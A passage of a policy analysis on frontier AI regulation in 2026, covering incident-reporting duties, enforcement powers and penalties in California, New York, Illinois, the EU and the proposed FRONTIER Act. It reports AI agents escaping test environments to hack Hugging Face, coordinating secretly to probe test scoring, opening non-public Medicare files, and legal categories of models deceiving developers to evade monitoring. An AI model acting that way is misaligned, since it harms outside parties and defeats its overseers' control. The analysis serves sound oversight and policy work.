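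The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a slower and more public exchange for the G7. Under its reporting framework, launched in February 2025, organisations can show how they apply the code of conduct from the Hiroshima AI Process by answering a questionnaire. It covers identifying and managing risks, security, transparency, internal governance, labels for AI-generated content, research and wider benefits to society. The OECD publishes the answers online. The first 20 or so participants included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Japanese companies such as Fujitsu and NTT.

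A common questionnaire makes it easier to compare companies from different countries, and a small developer can learn from a large one's answers. However, participation is voluntary and the OECD does not audit the answers, so a company can describe its best practices and leave out a release whose testing it cut short. The framework also does little to address the Japanese drafters' first scenario, in which the developer's home country takes no part in the Hiroshima process.

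### What officials can do with the reports

A report is useful only if the recipient can assess it and ask for more information. California legislators changed the recipient of incident reports late in the process, from the attorney general to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the digests of successive versions of the bill on CalMatters' Digital Democracy website. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses still estimated the cost of the reporting work only for the Department of Justice, at about $2 million a year for eight posts for lawyers, analysts, computer specialists and secretaries. That estimate included setting up the reporting system and reviewing incident reports, which the final bill assigned to the Office of Emergency Services.

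Recruitment is also difficult because developers compete with the state for the same small group of people and can usually pay more. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the California law, describes the approach as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose evidence while government bodies verify their claims. One of the report's 13 writers, Michael Chen, has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. Another now works at Anthropic, and one of its advisers works at OpenAI.

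The California act gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to require a company to answer questions about a quarterly summary. If a company writes that it found a risk and "addressed" it, the office can ask how, but the company may decline. The attorney general has stronger powers, and CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports a case in which he used one, but a subpoena is a drastic way to clarify a vague sentence. The EU's AI Office can formally demand documents and answers, and because companies know this, its officials can often get an explanation informally.

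The quality of the reports also depends on their form. American banks file quarterly reports on standard forms, so a supervisor can quickly see that one bank's bad loans have doubled while its competitors' have not. California's summaries have no standard form. In November 2026 an expert group convened by Governor Newsom recommended that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). An official with no training in AI could notice if that figure tripled in a quarter, provided the state defined what to count.

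Almost no public evidence shows how either office has used its routine reports. California consulted the Office of Emergency Services when preparing the November recommendations, according to Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), so the office's experience may have influenced them. But as of early December 2026, the state appears not to have published how many summaries it has received, or whether any led to a question or a change at a company.

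After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July, the state said that the event did not meet the threshold for a compulsory incident report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). That left the quarterly summary as the main routine way for the state to learn about the underlying risk. Even the summary might not have covered it, because the agents were being evaluated and the act does not define "internal use". A company could argue that testing a model is different from using it.

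The AI Office has also not published an account of what it has learned from model reports. It made its first formal requests for information in August 2026, which suggests that it wanted details it did not already have.

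## Reporting safety incidents

Lawmakers have added a separate duty to report certain incidents within days or hours, because a quarterly summary can reach a state office three months after a dangerous event, too late for officials to warn anyone. This duty applies to every frontier developer under the American laws, regardless of revenue, and to providers of models with systemic risk in the EU.

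| Regime | Events that count | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Theft of weights or loss of control, if someone dies or is injured; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority for 24-hour reports | Official review; anonymised yearly report from January 2027 |
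| New York RAISE Act | As in California | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | Office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for 24-hour reports | Official review; yearly report from January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | Emergency management agency and attorney general; a suitable authority for 24-hour reports | Official review; yearly report from January 2029 |
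| EU AI Act and Code | Serious harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Under the Code, awareness that the model was involved | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Under the Code, regular updates and a final report |
| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Any unauthorised access to weights or loss of control; otherwise as in California | Facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | Under Secretary for AI Security; a law enforcement agency for 24-hour reports | Official review; copies to states that opt in; yearly report from January 2028 |

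### Which events count

According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a "critical safety incident" in California is any of four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
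- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

The committee records that legislators narrowed some categories from earlier drafts to cover only events that cause actual harm. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows that the enacted law includes the injury condition for incidents involving model weights. The same four categories appear in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

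The injury condition can delay a report until it is of little use as a warning. Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the complete weights of the most capable American model. If nobody is hurt at the time, the developer doesn't have to report the theft to any of the three states. If someone uses the stolen model in a deadly attack two years later, the theft becomes reportable only then. Under the bill text on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, the FRONTIER Act has no injury condition for weights or for loss of control, so the developer would have to report the theft within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened.

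The condition also weakens the states' 24-hour rule, which applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only once it has killed or injured someone. If a model escaped and began interfering with hospital equipment without deceiving its developer, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report until a patient was harmed. The rule is therefore weakest when a quick warning could do the most good, although few companies would want to make that argument in public and a court would probably look for a way to reject it.

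The federal bill's weakness, by contrast, is that it may cover trivial incidents. An employee who opens a folder of model weights without permission and closes it a minute later has arguably caused a reportable incident. The bill also does not define "loss of control", which could mean that a model has copied itself to a computer its developer can't reach, or only that an agent took a single action outside its instructions.

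The EU's AI Act requires providers to report a "serious incident", which it defines as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of several kinds of harm:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

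Under the EU AI Act, a single death is enough to make an incident serious, however the model contributed to it, and property damage does not have to reach a billion dollars. But the Act's list of serious incidents omits the theft of model weights. The Code of Practice sets its signatories a deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which include weight theft and cyberattacks. A provider that has not signed could argue that a theft is not a serious incident if it has not yet harmed anyone. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be.

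### What starts the clock

Suppose a developer's staff notice strange network traffic on 1 March. On 4 March they find evidence in the logs that one of the company's models caused it, and on 18 March investigators confirm this. Under the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act, the company must report the incident by 7 March, because the evidence found on 4 March is enough to support a reasonable belief.

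California gives a company 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the company discovered the incident on 4 March, its deadline is 19 March. If it can argue that it discovered the incident only when its investigators were sure, on 18 March, the deadline is 2 April.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents with California's 15-day deadline, but it is unclear when New York's 72 hours begin. They run from either a determination that an incident has occurred or facts that support a reasonable belief that one has, and the act does not specify that the earlier date governs. A company could therefore claim the later deadline. The new office could settle this by regulation.

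None of these reporting deadlines runs from the time of the incident, so a company that monitors its models badly gets more time to report. American health privacy rules address this by treating a data breach as discovered on the day the organisation would have known of it with reasonable diligence. A similar clause would suit AI developers, who keep detailed logs of what their agents do but may not read them for weeks.

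The Code sets its deadlines by type of harm. A signatory has two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for the other kinds of harm. A breach may warrant faster reporting than a death because an intruder may still be inside the system, while it can take days to connect a death to something a model wrote.

The first report can be short. In the three states, it contains the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain description, and the reporting form must also cover whether the company was using the model internally. Amending the report later is optional in these states, but the Code requires the company to update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

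### Two events of 2026

In July OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* dates the start of the incident to 9 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

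In the second event, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal in June. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September.

The table applies each law to both events, as if all the laws had been in force and the models had been large enough to be covered. The Medicare dates assume discovery on 31 August, the latest possible date.

| Law | Hugging Face | Medicare files |
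|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Probably not reportable; otherwise due by 4 August | Not reportable |
| New York and Illinois | Probably not reportable; otherwise due by 23 July | Not reportable |
| EU AI Act and Code | Probably reportable, by 25 July under the Code | Doubtful; if reportable, by 5 September under the Code |
| FRONTIER Act | Reportable by 23 July | Depends on the meaning of "loss of control"; if reportable, by 3 September |

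Under the state definitions, the Hugging Face attack does not meet the tests for incidents involving model weights or loss of control, because nobody died or was injured. It probably does not qualify under the catastrophic-risk category either. That category covers cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, but the damage was far below the billion-dollar threshold, and it is hard to argue that a catastrophic risk "materialised" when no catastrophe occurred.

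The remaining possibility is deception. In its August investigation, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test was scored. A regulator could argue that agents which secretly coordinate and target the scoring system are subverting their developer's monitoring. OpenAI could reply that breaking out of a test environment is not the same as deceiving anyone. The exclusion for tests would probably not help OpenAI, because it had designed the test to measure hacking, not whether the agents would deceive it. The regulator would also have to show that the deception itself revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

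California's officials were probably right that the event did not meet the threshold in the law as written. But the law's wording is poorly suited to an event in which hundreds of agents attacked another company without human direction.

The FRONTIER Act gives a much clearer answer, because agents that leave a closed environment and attack an outside company are out of control in any ordinary sense. The remaining doubt is when the 72 hours began. If OpenAI's staff had seen enough in the logs before 20 July to suspect their own agents, the period would have started earlier.

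In the EU, the attack fits the Code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches, and OpenAI has signed the Code. It is less clear whether the AI Act applied at all. The Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that specialists therefore consider the Act inapplicable, while a Commission official has argued that it can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

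The official has the better argument, because an agent that attacks a real company over the open internet is no longer in a laboratory test, whatever its developer intended. The Commission also treats everything built from one pretraining run as a single model, so an unreleased version may belong to a model that is already on the European market. But a wholly new model that escaped before its release and harmed only computers outside Europe might well fall outside the Act.

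The Medicare event fits none of the categories in the state definitions. The agent didn't access or change any model weights, opening files does not count as bodily injury, and the deception category covers only deception of the developer.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a report would be due only if the agent's behaviour amounted to a loss of control. The case for that is fairly strong if the agent got around a restriction that OpenAI had set. But if the agent simply followed a link that the portal's operators had failed to protect, OpenAI could argue that it never lost control of the agent, which was doing its task too zealously. If there was a loss of control, a report on 10 September would have been at least a week late.

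It is also unclear whether European law covers this incident. Exposing health records might breach EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, but those obligations may not cover Australian patients' records on an Australian government system. The Code's category of cybersecurity breaches has no such limit, but opening a few files may not count as "serious".

### What companies have reported

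The Commission has confirmed receiving at least one formal incident report. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reported on 7 September that it came from OpenAI and that the Commission was examining it. Between May and July, agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as their own noticeboard. Four outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents. The Commission's spokesman would not say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether it came without undue delay.

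According to Euractiv, the Commission has also confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on another recent event, the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Messages on a wiki do not obviously do more serious harm than that incident, and the different treatment suggests that companies are still guessing where the threshold for reporting lies.

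Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about their hacking incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials described this as bilateral contact and were still considering whether to follow up formally. The duty to report had applied for almost a year by then, but the Commission could not enforce it until 2 August.

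California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, so until the first yearly summary appears, the public will learn of a filing only if the developer or the state discloses it. Readers may be able to guess who filed even from an anonymised summary, because the law covers so few companies. The duties in New York and Illinois begin in January 2027, and nobody can file under the FRONTIER Act unless Congress passes it.

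### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Aviation authorities learned the value of reporting near misses after TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain near Washington in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

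The American authorities responded by setting up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. NASA runs the system and now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year from pilots, controllers and others. It removes the names and passes on warnings about hazards. The aviation regulator, a separate agency, generally does not penalise a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days and meets certain other conditions.

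The AI laws have no equivalent. The three states' laws leave out near misses almost by definition, except for deception of the developer. The EU's Code mentions them mainly as background. A company that reports a serious incident should include any related pattern of near misses it has noticed. The FRONTIER Act would cover many more near misses because it does not require an injury.

A company has little reason to report a near miss voluntarily if the report could be used against it. In Illinois, every incident report goes directly to the attorney general, who can also sue the developer. In California, reports go to the state's emergency office instead, which separates reporting from enforcement somewhat. But the developer must still explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, and a cautious lawyer will not want to say that about a borderline case. An agency without power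 to punish, perhaps CAISI, could collect near misses more easily, as NASA does for aviation.

Outsiders can also reveal safety incidents. Independent researchers documented the DseWiki activity, and Hugging Face disclosed a break-in to its systems before OpenAI had traced the attack to OpenAI's agents. The three states and the FRONTIER Act let the public report incidents but require officials to review only developers' reports.

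### Too many reports, or too early

The usual objection to a broad definition of a safety incident is that officials will receive more trivial reports than they can handle. This is a real danger in cybersecurity. When the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, proposed a 72-hour reporting rule for critical infrastructure in 2024, it estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, which would file more than 200,000 reports by 2033.

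Frontier developers are far fewer. If eight of them each filed a report every week, an office would receive about 400 a year, which a small team could read. Anthropic's records also suggest that serious escapes are uncommon. After the Hugging Face attack, it reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its models had got into other organisations' systems, or about one in 47,000, according to Hardwareluxx. The company did the review itself, and a definition that included failed attempts would produce a higher figure, but the results do not suggest that an office would receive more reports than it could handle.

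The count also depends on how a single incident is defined. If regulators had counted a separate incident for each of the 3,103 agents on DseWiki, OpenAI would have owed thousands of reports about one problem. Regulators could avoid this by treating events with a common cause as one incident and having the company file a single report and update it.

Short deadlines create a different problem, because early reports are often wrong. At the end of July, The Indian Express still described the Hugging Face attack as the work of one agent. A month later, METR put the number at about 700. An official relying on the first account would have looked for a single faulty agent and missed the coordination among hundreds, which was more worrying.

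But 15 days is a long time to leave other companies unwarned. Another developer using similar test software could suffer the same kind of escape in the meantime. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, addresses this by requiring reports in stages, with an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The Code's updates are similarly staged. The American laws require only a short first statement, so 72 hours is not much of a burden. They would work better if they also required a final report, since a developer whose first statement was mistaken currently has no duty to correct it.

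## Investigation, orders and penalties

Officials who receive an incident report or a worrying risk summary need powers to investigate whether the developer broke the law and to make it change its conduct. The EU can impose large fines and remove a model from the market. The American states rely mostly on lawsuits by their attorneys general, and South Korea relies on corrective orders backed by small fines. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a penalty against a developer for breaching its special duties on severe risks, although California has sued OpenAI under older laws.

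### From questions to fines in the EU

The Commission alone enforces the AI Act's duties on model providers. If its AI Office suspects that a company released a model with systemic risk without looking for outside evaluators, it would normally start with a request for information under Article 91. The request must state its purpose, the deadline and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Office could ask for the company's correspondence with evaluators and the dates of its tests.

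The Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 if the answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the scientific panel. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* explains that the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and demand access to the model. Under a draft of the detailed rules, this access may include source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, according to the law firm CMS. With the weights, testers could examine a version of the model that does not refuse requests.

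Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to meet its basic duties (such as those on documentation and copyright), to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The Act sets no such express condition for withdrawing a model, which is odd because withdrawal is much harsher. A court would probably still expect strong evidence, since EU law requires official measures to be proportionate. Although these are formally requests, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses them.

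The Commission can fine a provider that broke its duties intentionally or negligently, gave misleading answers or refused access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide yearly turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 101*. The fixed sum can be a larger share of turnover for smaller companies, such as 15 percent for a provider with a turnover of 100 million euros.

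The Commission must first send the provider its preliminary findings. Under the procedural regulation published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the provider can reply in writing and see the file. If the provider challenges the fine, the EU's Court of Justice may cancel, reduce or increase it, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 12 (Art. 99 — 101) — Penalties*.

The Commission has so far used only the first of these powers.

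| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers take effect |
| 10 August | The procedural regulation on evaluations and fines enters into force |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information |
| 6 November | The Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents |
| 24 November | The Commission has both companies' replies |

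Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, but that was probably when the Commission made them public. One set of requests concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

In its November questions, the Commission asked directly about the escapes from test environments: how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

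Formal proceedings had not begun in October, although some news outlets were describing an investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

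In any proceedings, the companies could argue that the Act exempts research before a model goes on sale. But as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) points out, Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks from developing a model as well as from selling it. The Commission could therefore build a case on poor risk assessment without having to show that every rule in the Act applies inside a test environment.

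Uuk describes an open letter in which three civil society groups and their supporters urge EU leaders to use all the powers, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They also ask for more capacity to check companies' claims about compute and test results. The Commission has begun building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until they are ready, it will struggle to challenge a company that insists its model is safe.

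### Lawsuits by the American states

In California, only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois attorney general enforces that state's law. To force a model off the market, any of these officials would have to ask a court for an injunction.

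California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, regardless of the developer's size, but the law does not clearly define a single violation. If a company skips a promised test and then sells the model for 90 days, the attorney general might count one violation or 90, so the total could be $1 million or $90 million. How violations are counted could matter more in such a case than whether the company skipped the test.

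Neither California's law nor New York's gives members of the public a right to sue over a breach of the framework or reporting duties. Such a right would help if an attorney general were too busy to act, or reluctant to sue an important local employer. It would also invite lawsuits over minor, harmless departures from a framework, which would give developers another reason to write vague frameworks. Someone injured by a model can still sue for negligence and use the developer's breach of its framework as evidence.

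### The Midas Project's complaint

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about six weeks after the law took effect. On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated High for cyber risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that the framework required safeguards for such a model, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. The safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

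According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI denied breaking the law. The company read its framework as requiring the safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the wording ambiguous and had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. The model lacked this autonomy, according to the company's tests and its internal safety group.

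The case depends on what the framework meant on the day of release and whether the model lacked long-range autonomy. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the framework's wording was clear and that OpenAI should have followed its plan or changed it before the release. On autonomy, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test and relied on proxies, while the Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

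OpenAI's reading is possible, but a clarification released with the model is weak evidence of what an older document meant. As written, SB 53's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not the separate duty to comply with the framework, so an honest misreading might not be a defence. However, a judge might be reluctant to penalise a company for breaking a promise that reasonable people could read in two ways.

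The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It does not appear to have announced any finding, lawsuit or penalty over the release since then, so the allegation remains unproven.

### Cases under general law

California's largest case so far concerns the Hugging Face attack. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November, and his office alleged that it had used a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew to be dangerous (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

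The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws, not SB 53. The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and misleading the public about its safeguards. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That count comes from OpenAI's own reports and does not mean that agents carried out 80 successful attacks.

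The older laws suit this case in some ways. Unfair-competition law covers misleading statements to customers, and nuisance law lets a court order a company to stop endangering the public even if nobody has died. California is seeking an injunction, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

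At that rate, 80 violations by two defendants would come to only 400,000 dollars, but the size of any penalty against OpenAI will depend heavily on what the court counts as a violation. Californian courts can count violations by the number of misleading communications. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about 302 million dollars in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at 1,250 dollars per violation.

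OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The company said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with the attorney general. In its complaint, California disputes the last point and accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. No court has ruled on either account.

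Florida has also sued OpenAI, accusing the company and Sam Altman of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Attorney General Uthmeier later asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless a third party oversaw it (Tom's Hardware, *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*). Florida has no frontier-model statute like California's, so the request tests how far a court will go under general law.

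Reuters reported in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating the industry. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, including false claims about safety. For a first offence, it usually issues an order, and the company faces penalties if it later breaks that order. It can't penalise a company merely for lacking a safety framework, because no federal law requires one.

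### Corrective orders in South Korea

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate a company it suspects of neglecting its safety duties and order the company to correct the problem. A company that disobeys faces an administrative fine of up to 30 million won (about 20,000 dollars). As in the Japanese draft of 2024, weak risk management does not lead directly to a fine.

The ministry has also promised a grace period of at least a year from January 2026, when it will generally not impose fines. This gives companies time to learn the rules. Even the full fine would cost a global developer less than a few days of legal advice. The order matters more than the fine, especially if Korean customers and public bodies refuse to buy from a company that ignores it.

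### Daily penalties and emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would set penalties of up to 1 million dollars per violation per day. The US Attorney General and the attorneys general of states that opt in could sue for them. A developer that reported an incident a week late could owe up to 7 million dollars, and one that ignored three duties for 90 days could owe up to 270 million. Because the maximum penalty would grow every day, a developer would have a reason to fix a breach even after officials had discovered it.

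The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A licensed verifier's referral could prompt such an order, but the Secretary could act without one. The Office of Rep. Trahan describes two stages:

- A provisional order requires a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. The Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
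- A final order requires a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk and lasts up to 90 days. The Secretary can renew it only with a fresh finding.

If the Secretary issued a provisional order on 1 March and a final one on 15 April, the restrictions would end by 14 July unless the Secretary renewed them. They would end sooner if the developer met the order's conditions or the risk passed. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then take the case to the federal district court in Washington, and from there to the appeals court. A developer that broke an order could face penalties of up to 10 million dollars per violation per day, and a wilful breach would be a crime.

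The time limits make it harder for a Secretary to punish a company indefinitely for political reasons, and Congress would receive a copy of every order. But a developer may need more than 135 days to repair a dangerous model. To keep the restrictions in place, a Secretary would have to make a new finding every three months, possibly while the same case was still in court.

The bill also defines the danger broadly. An imminent catastrophic risk is a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is only a foreseeable and material possibility of disaster. Under a literal reading, a model could present an imminent risk even if any disaster were years away, because the risk would already exist. A court would probably give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but the sponsors could avoid the dispute by requiring that the harm itself be likely to occur soon.

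If a Secretary were unwilling to restrict an important American company, neither a verifier nor a state could impose an emergency order in the Secretary's place.

### How breaches come to light

Officials cannot use any of these powers until they suspect a problem, and the company's own staff are often the most likely to know about one. California bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a breach of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and tell directors about reports every quarter.

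An employee who suffers retaliation for reporting can sue. If, for example, the employee shows that the report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Placing this burden on the company matters because companies rarely write down that they are firing someone for speaking out.

California's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers a red-teamer who learns that managers ignored a test result, but probably not a salesperson who overhears the same thing. The salesperson would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct. New York relies on its general labour law to protect whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors list no whistleblower provision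 in their summary of the bill.

Mätzler reports that the EU's AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. These companies may notice problems that the developer's staff don't, such as a sudden change in a model's behavior after an update. EU law also forbids retaliation against people who report breaches at work, but this may be of little use to an employee in San Francisco, who would normally have to rely on American law after losing their job.

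Rules against false statements also help outsiders. A watchdog group can't inspect a developer's computers, but it can compare the developer's published framework with its safety report, as the Midas Project did. If the company didn't do what it promised, the group has evidence of that without needing a leak.

Some breaches are hard to find because the company doesn't know about them. According to the California complaint, OpenAI says it did not know it had lost control of its agents until Hugging Face told it about the attack. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that EU commissioner Henna Virkkunen said companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing, and that the Commission has learned of some incidents from the press.

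### Whether the penalties deter

A company that weighs only money will obey a rule if the expected penalty is greater than its gain from breaking it. Write F for the penalty, q for the chance that the authorities catch the company and impose it, and G for the gain. The penalty deters if

qF > G

For a developer with yearly revenue of 20 billion dollars, the last column shows the largest gain that each penalty would outweigh if the chance of being caught were 25 percent.

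| Penalty | Amount | Share of yearly revenue | Largest gain outweighed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One violation at California's maximum | $1 million | 0.005% | $250,000 |
| $1 million a day for 90 days | $90 million | 0.45% | $22.5 million |
| 3 percent of turnover, the EU maximum | $600 million | 3% | $150 million |

Suppose the developer can make an extra 50 million dollars in profit by skipping a month of tests and releasing its model early. California's 1 million dollar penalty for one violation, an amount the company takes in every 26 minutes, could not deter it even if detection were certain. A daily penalty over 90 days would deter it only if the chance of being caught exceeded about 56 percent. The EU's maximum penalty would deter it if that chance exceeded about 8 percent.

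These figures use maximum penalties, and regulators usually impose less. In July the Commission fined Google a total of 890 million euros under the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment. That is well under 1 percent of its parent company's yearly revenue, although the act allows fines of up to 10 percent. If the Commission imposed a tenth of the AI Act's maximum fine, the 600 million in the table would become 60 million, and the chance of being caught would have to exceed 83 percent.

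The formula also leaves out costs that can be much larger than a fine. If a public finding that the company had lied about its tests drove away 1 percent of its business, it would lose 200 million dollars of revenue a year. People harmed by the model could sue for damages. If a fifth of the company's revenue came from the EU, a 90-day withdrawal from that market would cost it nearly 1 billion dollars in sales. An American emergency order could cost more, because it could also stop the company from using the model to develop the next one.

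The threat of losing a market works only if companies believe officials will carry it out. Withdrawing a model would also hurt the hospitals, banks and software firms that depend on it. Bloomberg warns that even formal EU investigations could increase tensions with the Trump administration, which accuses the EU of targeting American companies. California also has a financial interest in the industry. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI investment, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta still sued OpenAI, which makes the threat of enforcement in California more credible.

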